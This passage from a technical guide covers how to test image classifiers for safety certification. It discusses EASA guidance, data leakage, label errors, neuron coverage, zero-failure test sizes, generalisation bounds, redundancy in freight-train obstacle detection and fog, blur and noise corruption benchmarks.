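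Two images in the same cell can differ in many ways. One may show a clean sign, while another shows a sign with a maintenance truck parked in front of it or a new red billboard behind it. EASA acknowledges that no one can codify every possible background and that checks on simple parameters may be too shallow for images. Engineers also cannot tag an object they have not thought of, such as a deer on the taxiway.

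Some checks therefore use the images themselves. The MLEAP Consortium converted the aircraft photographs to greyscale to apply principal component analysis to them. Greyscale would be a poor choice for holding-position signs, because their red background distinguishes them from many other signs.

EASA also describes a framework from its first project with Daedalean, in which developers build a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. The function must return a high probability for suitable data sets and a low one for unsuitable ones. It needs no labels, so testing it takes little effort. But the developers have to supply the unsuitable examples, so the function can pass the test and still fail to detect a kind of unsuitable image that they didn't include.

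### Keeping the test set independent

Even a complete and representative test set gives a misleading score if much of it is identical or nearly identical to the training data, a problem called leakage. Suppose a camera records 50 frames as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the developers assign each frame at random, with an 80% chance of training and a 20% chance of testing. Each test frame then has about 39 near-copies in the training set, so the network can score well by memorizing that particular sign and the hangar behind it.

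EASA's rule for safety-related applications is that the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. Taken literally, this would allow the split in this example, because neighbouring frames differ in at least a few pixels. EASA also says that developers could relax independence for less critical applications and accept some overlap, but that would weaken the evidence considerably.

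To prevent leakage, developers should assign whole groups of related images to either the training set or the test set. For a medical classifier the group is usually the patient, because training on a patient's left eye could help the classifier with the right eye in the test set. For a car the group may be the drive, and for an aircraft it may be the airport. The right group depends on what the classifier will encounter for the first time in use. If airlines will use the sign reader at airports that are not in the training data, its developers need to hold out entire airports for testing. The sign reader's requirements name the same three airports for all its data sets, so a test that follows them provides no evidence about how it performs at other airports.

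Near-duplicates can remain after a careful split, for instance when two photographers record the same damage. The MLEAP Consortium used the tool Cleanlab and found 143 near-duplicates among the 3,659 training images of dents and five among the 522 test images. For lightning strikes it found two among 28 training images, which it considered more worrying because the set was small. The consortium published counts for each set separately, so readers cannot tell from them whether any test image has a near-duplicate in the training set.

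Developers who reuse a test set also tend to pick a lucky version. Suppose they test 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true error rate of 5%, on the same 1,000 images. Chance typically moves each measured error rate by about 0.7 percentage points. If the measured rates vary independently, the best of the 20 will show an error rate of about 3.7%, although it is no better than the others. In practice, versions of one classifier tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the effect. EASA warns that returning to the data or the training settings after a poor test result may invalidate the test set.

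### Errors in the labels

Evaluators compare the classifier's answers with labels that people or software assigned, and some of those labels are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, then asked crowd workers to check them. The workers confirmed about half of the flagged labels as errors. On average, 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, with rates of about 6% for ImageNet, 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These are minimum figures because the algorithm could have missed other errors.

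Even the lowest of these rates is too high for a strict acceptance criterion. A perfect classifier tested on labels with 0.15% errors would appear to make 1.5 mistakes per 1,000 images. The sign reader in the earlier example was allowed 0.5 misses per 1,000 encounters, so it could fail the test without making a mistake.

Label errors can also change which classifier looks best. Northcutt and colleagues found that a smaller network, ResNet-18, would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6 percentage points. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan and colleagues later reviewed the mistakes that leading models still made on ImageNet and judged nearly half to be acceptable answers, often because a picture fits more than one label.

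Reviewers can correct a test set by rechecking every image where the classifier and the label disagree. This removes errors wrongly counted against the classifier but misses images where both are wrong in the same way, so the corrected score favours the classifier. A fair review also includes a random sample of images where the classifier and the label agree.

Automated tools alone are not enough to find label errors. Cleanlab flagged three apparent errors in the aircraft photographs, but the MLEAP Consortium inspected them and found that the original label was better in all three cases. The trial was weak because the consortium had to run Cleanlab on images it had used to train and tune the model.

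### Coverage of the network itself

Testers can also measure how much of the network a test set activates. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as a counterpart of statement coverage in ordinary software. A neuron counts as covered if its output is above a threshold, chosen by the testers, for at least one image in the test set. Neuron coverage is the fraction of the network's neurons that are covered.

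Researchers have proposed finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes k-multisection coverage, for which testers record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training images, divide that range into k sections, and count how many sections the test images reach. For boundary coverage, they count outputs outside the range. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) provide a tool that calculates these and several other measures, and they apply the measures to networks including TaxiNet, which was built for autonomous taxiing.

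The basic measure varies widely between experiments. In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 MNIST test images through three networks and covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost 100%. The choice of network and threshold can explain much of such a difference, so a coverage figure means little unless both are stated. The 2019 paper also reports finding more faulty behaviour after coverage had reached 100%.

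In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage leads to better tests. They added a goal of activating more varied neurons to algorithms that search for misclassified images. Test sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects. Their images also looked less natural, and the networks' answers were more biased towards particular classes. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also reports a weak link between coverage and a network's resistance to altered inputs.

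Supporters of neuron coverage can reply that these results count against generating images to raise coverage, not against measuring the coverage of real images. Pei and colleagues found that images of the same class activate more neurons in common than images of different classes do, so a test set that leaves many neurons inactive may lack some kinds of image. This supports treating low coverage as a warning sign, but not treating high coverage as evidence that a test set is adequate.

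The MLEAP Consortium tried neuron coverage on the lightning-strike model with a test set of only three images, at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.85. At 0.55, most of the first half of the network was inactive, and some units in the last layer were never active. The consortium inferred that the network had spare capacity and had not overfitted. It concluded that the model had learned a robust representation, which hinted that the data sets were representative, at least of one another. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because units may have stayed inactive only for lack of variety in the three images. The consortium's advice to compare several thresholds instead of relying on one is better founded.

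*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still justifies coverage by analogy with code, where executing more statements makes testers more likely to find a fault. The analogy is weak because a test can check whether a statement does what it was written to do, whereas a neuron usually contributes to the scores of many classes, and activating it once does not show that it contributes correctly to any of them.

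## How much a passed test proves about the error rate

Suppose evaluators run the sign reader on 1,000 encounters with holding-position signs and it misses none. A classifier that misses one sign in 2,000, the limit calculated earlier, would get the same result 61% of the time. A classifier that misses signs at six times that rate would still get it 5% of the time. A run of 1,000 encounters is therefore too short to show that the sign reader meets its criterion.

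### A test without a miss

Let p be the true probability of a miss per encounter. If the encounters are independent and come from the same distribution as those in use, the probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators want this probability to be at most 5% for any classifier whose miss rate is above the limit. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 5 × 10⁻⁴, n is 5,990. When p is small, n is close to 3 ÷ p, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. At two holding-position signs per hour, 5,990 encounters take about 3,000 flight hours, or roughly a year of flying for one airliner.

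If a classifier passes this test, evaluators can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below the limit. This means that a classifier with a miss rate above the limit would pass at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a classifier that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit. If a developer submits only classifiers with miss rates above the limit, about one in twenty may still pass, and all of those will have miss rates above it.

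### Allowing for some misses

A test that allows no misses often rejects good classifiers. A classifier with a true miss rate of 10⁻⁴, one-fifth of the limit, has a 45% chance of missing at least one sign in 5,990. Evaluators can allow up to k misses if they increase the number of encounters, n, until a classifier with a miss rate p exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of k or fewer misses. This chance is the sum of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to k, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i encounters out of n.

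| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a classifier with a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,990 | 55% |
| 1 | about 9,490 | 75% |
| 2 | about 12,590 | 87% |
| 5 | about 21,020 | 98% |

Evaluators have to choose a row before the test. Suppose they plan for 5,990 encounters, see one miss, and then extend the test to 9,490, hoping to see no more. A classifier whose miss rate is exactly at the limit can then pass at either stage, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

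The same sum gives a confidence interval for any test result. In the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, the upper limit is the error rate p at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. For 30 errors in 1,000 images, the interval runs from 2.0% to 4.3%. An acceptance test only needs the upper limit, so evaluators can calculate it with 5% instead of 2.5%. When k = 0, this is the same calculation as for a test without errors.

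### Several conditions at once

If evaluators want a limit for each of four weather conditions, they run four tests, and each test adds a chance that a classifier with too high a miss rate will pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of this error by the number of tests, which leaves 1.25% for each condition. Each condition then needs ln 0.0125 ÷ ln(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁴) = 8,762 encounters without a miss, or about 35,000 in total. Collecting enough encounters in snow and fog, which are rare, could take years.

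The correction is necessary if the developers can keep the conditions that pass and drop the others, for example by approving the sign reader for fair weather and rain only. If a failure in any condition rejects the classifier altogether, 5,990 encounters in each condition are enough. A classifier whose error rate in fog is too high has at most a 5% chance of passing the fog test, so its chance of passing all four tests is also at most 5%.

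### Video frames are not independent tests

A camera that records 30 frames of each sign produces 180,000 frames in 6,000 encounters. These frames are not 180,000 independent tests, because errors often continue from one frame to the next, as with the dirty sign in low sun.

Let r be the correlation between the errors on two frames of the same encounter, and v the variance of the error on a single frame. The average error over m frames of an encounter has a variance of (v ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1)r). The first factor is the variance for independent frames, and the second, called the design effect, is the increase due to correlation. With 30 frames per encounter and r = 0.9, the design effect is 27.1, so the 180,000 frames are equivalent to about 6,600 independent ones. An evaluator who found no errors and ignored the correlation would claim an error rate below 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, but the data support an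 upper bound of only about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴.

Evaluators can estimate the correlation r only from errors, and a good classifier makes few. Counting encounters instead of frames avoids the correlation between frames, but encounters can also be correlated. Suppose the 6,000 encounters consist of 100 at each of 60 airports. A correlation of only 0.05 between encounters at the same airport gives a design effect of 5.95, so the 6,000 encounters provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

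*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a test set of 3,488 images for a runway detector built by Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. The images come from only nine flights, an average of about 388 per flight, so even a correlation of 0.1 between images from the same flight would make the set equivalent to only about 90 independent images. Xwing keeps all images of one landing in the same data set, which prevents leakage but does not make the images independent.

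### Reweighting by operating conditions

The invented figures below apply the weighted average from the previous section to the sign reader's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

| Weather | Share of encounters in use | Miss rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 85% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.85 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rain | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.20 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Snow | 2% | 1 × 10⁻³ | 0.20 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Fog | 3% | 8 × 10⁻³ | 2.40 × 10⁻⁴ |

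The contributions add up to an average miss rate of 3.65 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the limit. Fog accounts for two-thirds of the misses although it occurs in only 3% of encounters. If fog's true share is 6%, and the share of fair weather is correspondingly lower, the average rises to 6.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is over the limit. In general, the average changes by the sum of each condition's miss rate times the error in its share, so errors in the shares of conditions with high miss rates matter most.

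The miss rate in fog is itself an estimate. If it comes from eight misses in 1,000 encounters, its 95% interval runs from about 0.35% to 1.6%. Even if all the other figures were exact, the overall average miss rate could be anywhere from 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.0 × 10⁻⁴.

Testing more in fog narrows this range. The estimate of the average miss rate is most precise when evaluators divide the encounters among conditions in proportion to w_c × √(e_c(1 − e_c)), where w_c is the share of condition c in use and e_c is its miss rate. In this example, that puts about 20% of the test encounters in fog and halves the variance of the estimate compared with a test of the same size that follows the operational mix.

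### Generalisation bounds

EASA also asks applicants for a generalisation bound, a probabilistic limit on how far the error in use can exceed the error measured in development. One approach from statistical learning theory derives the bound from the training images, without a separate test set. Training selects one network from an enormous family because it does well on those images, so the bound has to allow for how flexible the family is.

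The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs to which members of the family can assign two classes in every possible combination. For a VC dimension d, n training images and a probability δ that the bound fails, EASA gives the following bound on the gap between the training error and the error in use:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ n]

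With d = 10⁶ and n = 10⁶, the bound is √0.693, or about 0.83. This bound allows a network with no training errors to be wrong on up to 83% of new images, which is worse than the 50% error rate of guessing between two classes. Reducing the bound to 0.014 would take about 60 billion training images.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any average of independent results between 0 and 1. For a held-out test set of n images, it bounds the gap between the test error and the error in use at √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2n)), where δ is the maximum probability that the gap exceeds the bound. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0136, or about 0.014. It does not depend on the network's complexity because the developers froze the network before anyone used the test images, so the bound only has to hold for that one network.

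EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It accepts that sharper bounds may become usable, and until then it lets applicants obtain bounds from the test phase, though it notes that this requires a large test set. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) also finds current bounds too loose to assess a model in a given ODD, and notes that even small problems often need an impractical number of test points.

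Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a bound that does not depend on the VC dimension. It uses the distances between training and test images and the size of the network's weights, and they report that it agrees with experiments on MNIST. One of their results holds only if the number of training images does not exceed the number of input values per image, which is 784 for MNIST. The MLEAP Consortium lists misunderstood generalisation bounds among the common pitfalls and warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so the network with the better value may perform worse on new images.

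Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to strict criteria because it holds for any error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Its bound of 0.014 is 27 times the maximum error rate allowed for the sign reader. Evaluators would need about 7.4 million encounters to bound the gap between the measured and true error rates at 5 × 10⁻⁴. The exact binomial calculation requires only 5,990 encounters with no misses, because it accounts for how little results vary when errors are rare.

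Cima and colleagues warn that either calculation loses its guarantee if developers compare several networks on one test set without careful control. In the earlier example of 20 versions, a bound that holds for all 20 at once uses ln(40 ÷ δ) instead of ln(2 ÷ δ), which raises the bound from 0.014 to 0.018.

### Rates too low to test

The number of encounters needed is inversely proportional to the allowed error rate. Without the satellite barrier, the sign reader is allowed to miss at most one sign in 200,000. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 600,000 encounters without a miss, or a year of flying for 100 airliners. Showing that a system meets the target for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour, takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand systems running day and night.

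Butler and Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), as did Littlewood and Strigini in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In a Bayesian version, engineers first treat all failure rates as equally plausible. If the system then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t ÷ (t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of another 1,000 is only 50%.

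This arithmetic does not depend on how the program was written, so it applies equally to a neural network. It assumes, however, that the test is the only evidence engineers have. The replies to it rely on other evidence, redundant components or a more efficient choice of tests.

### Prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before its final test, for instance from earlier versions, simulation or the way it was developed. Suppose they are 90% sure that the sign reader's miss rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the only alternative they consider is 5 × 10⁻⁴. By Bayes' rule, about 1,500 encounters without a miss reduce the probability of the worse rate from 10% to 5%. Without prior evidence, engineers would need about 600,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5 × 10⁻⁶.

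However, almost all of the saving comes from the engineers' assumption that the rate could not be an intermediate value such as 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the required rate. A classifier with that rate gets through 1,500 encounters without a miss 93% of the time, compared with 99% at the required rate, so the test can hardly distinguish them. If the engineers had given the intermediate rate a substantial probability before the test, it would still have one after the classifier passed.

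Prior evidence is also harder to find for a classifier than for ordinary software. Engineers can argue that a short, carefully reviewed program may contain no faults, which would make its failure rate zero. They cannot argue this for a classifier that has already made errors in testing. Retraining changes the classifier's weights, so the record of an earlier version is only indirect evidence about the new one.

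### Redundancy: the Bremen freight trains

Redundancy lets engineers build a system with a very low failure rate from components whose much higher rates they can measure. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies this to driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h and sets the tolerable rate of undetected obstacles at 10⁻⁷ per hour.

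In this design, a detection module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, each with its own camera. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. A train carries three modules and brakes as soon as their outputs differ, so an obstacle goes undetected only if all six channels miss it.

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to measure a channel's errors by dividing the possible images into groups that the network treats alike. Testers draw random images until every known group has appeared at least once. Working out how many draws this takes is known as the coupon collector's problem. Ten equally common groups take 29 draws on average, but a single group that makes up 0.1% of images takes about 1,000 draws on average to appear.

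The testers estimate the miss rate and give it an upper confidence limit. They also estimate the probability p_u that an image belongs to an undiscovered group, assume the network would miss every obstacle in that group, and add p_u to the miss rate. Gleirscher and colleagues propose the coupon test because simple random sampling needs too many images at low error rates. They cite an estimate of about 10¹³ samples for a misclassification probability of 10⁻¹².

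The same obstacle applies to the coupon test. An undiscovered group stays hidden through n draws with probability (1 − p_u)ⁿ, so ruling it out takes about 3 ÷ p_u draws, just as in a test without a miss. The method does let testers show that their images include every known group.

For the risk calculation, Gleirscher and colleagues assume a miss probability of 4% per channel instead of measuring it. They note that published figures do not support anything below 2%. If the channels err independently, a module misses an obstacle with probability 0.04² = 0.0016, and all three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹. They assume that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day, which gives

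(2 ÷ 24) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ undetected obstacles per hour

This is about 290 times lower than the tolerable rate. The paper gives the rate for a single module as about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its own formula gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The error does not affect the final figure.

The assumption that the channels fail independently matters far more. Suppose all six channels miss one obstacle in 100,000, perhaps a dark object lying low between the rails. Undetected obstacles then occur at about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, eight times the tolerable rate. Meeting the tolerable rate requires that all six miss the same obstacle no more than once in 830,000. Engineers therefore still need evidence about a very rare event, and testing for it directly would take about 2.5 million obstacles, with none missed by all six channels.

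Gleirscher and colleagues propose a less demanding check. An algorithm identifies the pixels that led each channel to its answer, and a chi-square test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are not, the researchers infer that the channels' errors are independent. This inference is doubtful, because two channels can rely on unrelated pixels and still both fail on the same dark object. The researchers also note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, which do not include the errors of a trained network.

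### Rare-event sampling: Xwing's runway detector

In rare-event sampling, testers include conditions in which failure is likely far more often than they occur in use, then weight the results to correct for this. If condition x has probability p(x) in use and q(x) in the test, each failure in that condition counts as p(x) ÷ q(x) of a failure. For example, if a difficult condition occurs in one approach in 10,000 but makes up half of the tests, each failure in it counts as 0.0002 of a failure.

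Durand and colleagues apply a method of this type, Bayesian safety validation, to Xwing's runway detector. The detector finds the corners of the runway in a camera image, and other software uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. The researchers set the limit on the probability of an undetected runway at 10⁻⁴ per approach, with assurance level C. A random test would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure to show that the detector meets this limit.

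Their method works in four steps:

1. Engineers describe the ODD by a few parameters and give each a probability distribution. The example has two, the angle of the glide path and the distance to the runway.
2. A simulator produces an image for a chosen combination of values, and the detector either finds the runway or fails.
3. An algorithm fits a cheap statistical model, called a surrogate, which predicts the probability of failure for combinations that nobody has tried. It uses these predictions to choose the next test.
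4. After enough tests, engineers average the surrogate's predictions over the distributions from step 1 to estimate the overall probability of failure.

The researchers stopped after 33 iterations to illustrate a failed result. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the limit of 10⁻⁴. They suggest that using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway would bring the probability below the limit. Alternatively, developers could improve the network, provided that the certification team tells them only the general nature of the failures and keeps the images secret.

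A classifier with this failure rate would most likely pass 33 random tests without a failure, so the method finds failures far more efficiently than random testing. However, the estimate depends on the assumed distribution of distances, which is half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 nautical miles. This places 18% of images more than two miles from the runway. With a standard deviation of 2 miles, the share would be 28% and the estimate would rise, because the failures are concentrated at long range. Each test also uses a single image, whereas the limit applies to a whole approach with many correlated images.

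The surrogate covers only the parameters the engineers chose. A model based on angle and distance, for example, cannot represent a detector failure caused by low sun reflecting off a wet runway. Adding parameters helps, but it requires more tests and a simulator that reproduces each effect accurately. Durand and colleagues recommend flight tests at the points the algorithm selects, to check the simulator and the predicted boundary between success and failure. These flights can reveal errors at the selected points, but not a kind of failure that is missing from the parameters. A single failure of that kind in every 5,000 approaches would be enough to exceed the limit.

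## Testing under controlled changes such as fog, blur and noise

Only 3% of the sign reader's encounters in the earlier example happen in fog, so real images of signs in fog are scarce. Engineers can instead add fog to clear images they already have. The label of each original image is still correct for the foggy version. Engineers also control the amount of fog, so they can measure how much the classifier tolerates.

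### Running a severity sweep

A sweep changes one condition at a time:

1. Evaluators choose a change, such as fog, and a series of severities that runs from none to beyond the limit of the ODD.
2. They apply every severity to the same labelled test images.
3. They run the frozen classifier on all the versions and plot the error rate against severity.
4. They look for the severity at which the error rate exceeds the acceptance criterion.

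*Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) proposes a method of this kind for self-driving cars, using synthetic weather at increasing intensity. The table uses invented miss counts to show what a fog sweep might look like for the sign reader at 15 metres.

| Visibility | Light that gets through 15 m of fog | Misses in 1,000 encounters |
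|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 0 |
| 400 m | 89% | 0 |
| 200 m | 80% | 1 |
| 100 m | 64% | 4 |
| 50 m | 41% | 31 |
| 25 m | 17% | 240 |

The four misses at 100 metres are good evidence that the sign reader fails there, because a classifier with a miss rate exactly at the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁴ would miss three or more signs in 1,000 only 1.4% of the time. The single miss at 200 metres is inconclusive. The results at 400 metres include no misses, but showing that the sign reader meets the limit takes 5,990 encounters without a miss. The same 1,000 encounters run at six severities do not count as 6,000 independent ones. A sweep is therefore much better for finding where a classifier fails than for proving where it is safe.

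Brown and colleagues advise defence evaluators to look for "graceful degradation", in which performance falls gradually as the images get worse. If performance falls steeply near the edge of the ODD, a small error in measuring visibility could put the aircraft in conditions where the classifier fails often.

### Tying severity to physical units

The visibility column is meaningful only if the synthetic fog matches real fog of that density. One common meteorological definition of visibility, V, is the distance at which fog reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. The share of light that gets through a distance d is then t = e^(−3d/V). To add fog, engineers replace each pixel's brightness with t × (original brightness) + (1 − t) × (brightness of the fog). They need the distance d to the object at each pixel, which they can get from a laser scanner, a second camera or a simulated scene.

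Motion blur depends on how far the image moves across the sensor while the shutter is open. For a turning aircraft, the length of the blur in pixels is the focal length in pixels times the turn rate in radians per second times the exposure time in seconds. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a turn of 10 degrees per second, an exposure of 10 milliseconds gives a blur of 1.7 pixels. At dusk, the camera might need 30 milliseconds, which gives a blur of 5.2 pixels. *CIDPL* (2026) describes software for blur from the lens that uses the point-spread function, the pattern the lens makes from a single point of light.

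Sensor noise depends on how much light each pixel collects. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies randomly by about √N, which is 1% of the signal for 10,000 electrons and 10% for 100. If engineers simulate night by darkening a daytime photograph a hundredfold, the noise shrinks with the signal and stays at 1%, so the test image is much cleaner than one a real camera would take at night.

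Testers may have to simplify a simulated change so that it runs fast enough. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that full physical models were too slow to run live on a vehicle's laser scanner, so its software keeps each laser point with probability e^(−αd), where d is the point's distance and α sets the severity. This formula accounts for distance correctly, but testers still have to work out which α corresponds to which visibility.

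Many benchmarks number their severities from 1 to 5 without linking them to physical quantities. If the operational design domain (ODD) requires visibility of at least 200 metres, a tester cannot tell whether "fog, severity 3" is inside it. The numbers are also not comparable across types of change. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Low-severity glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, reduced accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on average, while high-severity darkening reduced it by only 1.6 points.

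The label can also become doubtful at high severities. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of a standard benchmark because the damage often hides the object. A safety test should keep such images if the ODD includes those conditions, but the correct output may then be a warning that the image is too degraded to classify.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

The benchmark in question is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made from ImageNet's validation images. It has 15 types of corruption at five severities each, or 75 versions of every image:

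- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each classifier with AlexNet, an early network from 2012. If E(s,c) is a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

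CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] ÷ [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values of CE(c), written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. Relative mCE measures how much accuracy a network loses through corruption. It subtracts each network's error rate on clean images from each of its error rates on corrupted images before dividing.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
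|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but only because its error rate on clean images was lower. Its accuracy fell slightly more than AlexNet's when the images were corrupted. The larger networks made fewer errors on corrupted images and also lost less accuracy to corruption.

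mCE alone is of little use to a safety engineer. If a classifier's corruption error in fog rose from 66 to 96, its mCE would rise by only two points, because fog is one of 15 corruptions. The score also weights every corruption and severity equally, however often each occurs in the ODD, and readers can't tell the actual error rate from it because the errors are divided by AlexNet's. An evaluator should ask for all 75 error rates, one for each corruption at each severity.

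Two successors to ImageNet-C add more corruptions, one with 10 new ones and the other with 12 based on the three-dimensional layout of the scene. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests classifiers on all three benchmarks. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) explains that ImageNet-C applies its changes uniformly across the image, whereas the three-dimensional set uses depth and geometry. ImageNet-C's fog, for example, is a random cloud pattern that does not depend on distance, so a sign 10 metres away can look as foggy as a hangar 300 metres behind it.

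### Results for large pretrained models

Developers now often take a large model already trained on a huge collection of images and train only a small classifier on top of it. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several models used this way. On ImageNet-C, where a lower score is better, DINOv3 scores 19.6, Perception Encoder 22.7, the older DINOv2 24.1 and SigLIP 2 30.0. If these scores are mean corruption errors, which the results table does not specify, DINOv3 makes about a quarter as many errors on corrupted images as the ResNet-50 of 2019.

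In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on images altered by nine kinds of everyday editing, such as JPEG compression and contrast changes. They found that the models were generally not robust. The edits changed each model's internal description of an image, and classifiers built on these descriptions became less accurate.

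The averages in such studies can hide a few severe weaknesses. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models, and for most of the nine in the main comparison, at least 70% of the low-severity changes reduced accuracy by no more than one point. But the worst of the 133 settings reduced the accuracy of all nine by 26 to 34 points on the more visual of the two question sets. The largest losses came from resampling and geometric distortion rather than heavy noise or compression. Engineers can introduce resampling by accident when they install a camera with a different resolution, so they should include their own image-processing steps in the tests.

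### Metamorphic testing

The need for labels limits how many images evaluators can use. Metamorphic testing avoids this limit by checking the relation between the classifier's answers for an image and for a changed version of it. If a slight change of brightness cannot turn one sign into another, the classifier should give the same answer before and after the change. Testers can check this on any image without knowing the correct class, so they could use an airline's ordinary taxiing video.

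Hendrycks and Dietterich use this principle in a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P. Each test is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which an image gradually shifts, tilts, brightens or changes size. The flip probability is the share of pairs of neighbouring frames for which the classifier gives different answers. A ResNet-18 network had a flip probability of 15.6% when the image changed size, as a sign does when seen from an approaching aircraft.

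A flip means that at least one of the two answers is wrong, so the error rate over a long sequence must be at least about half the flip probability. For ResNet-18 this gives a minimum of nearly 8%, far below the network's 30.2% error rate on clean images. Metamorphic tests cannot detect errors that the classifier repeats consistently, so a classifier that reports "negative" for every image would pass them all.

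Testers also have to choose changes that don't affect the correct answer. Mirroring is safe for a photograph of a dog, but it reverses the arrow on a taxiway sign. In industrial inspection, some changes should alter the answer. *A framework for the automation of testing computer vision systems* (2021) proposes using modified images to test a system that grades the quality of riblet surfaces, which have fine grooves that reduce drag. A test could check that adding a scratch lowers the grade.

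### Searching for failing combinations

A classifier may tolerate fog and motion blur separately but fail when they occur together. Four changes, each at six levels including zero, give 1,296 combinations. Testing 1,000 images under each combination takes about 22 minutes at 1,000 images per second. Ten changes give about 60 million combinations, and the same test takes almost two years.

An automated search tests only a small share of the possible combinations of conditions such as fog, blur and noise. It starts with random combinations and measures the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class. It keeps the combinations with the smallest margins, alters them slightly and tests again. When the margin falls below zero, the classifier has made an error. Testers can then remove one condition at a time to find which are necessary for the failure.

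Another approach is to predict the results of most tests rather than run them. *TestifAI* (2026) predicts a network's robustness across a space of perturbations and checks its predictions against a baseline that runs every test. The evaluation includes classifiers for handwritten digits, small photographs and German traffic signs. The tests on photographs combine shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression and contrast.

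A search can show that a failure exists but not how often it would occur in use, because it targets difficult conditions. To estimate that frequency, engineers need the probability of each combination of conditions, as in the rare-event sampling of the runway detector. They also have to keep the search inside the ODD, or it may report failures in thick fog with sharp shadows, which hardly ever occur together.

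### Simulated scenes

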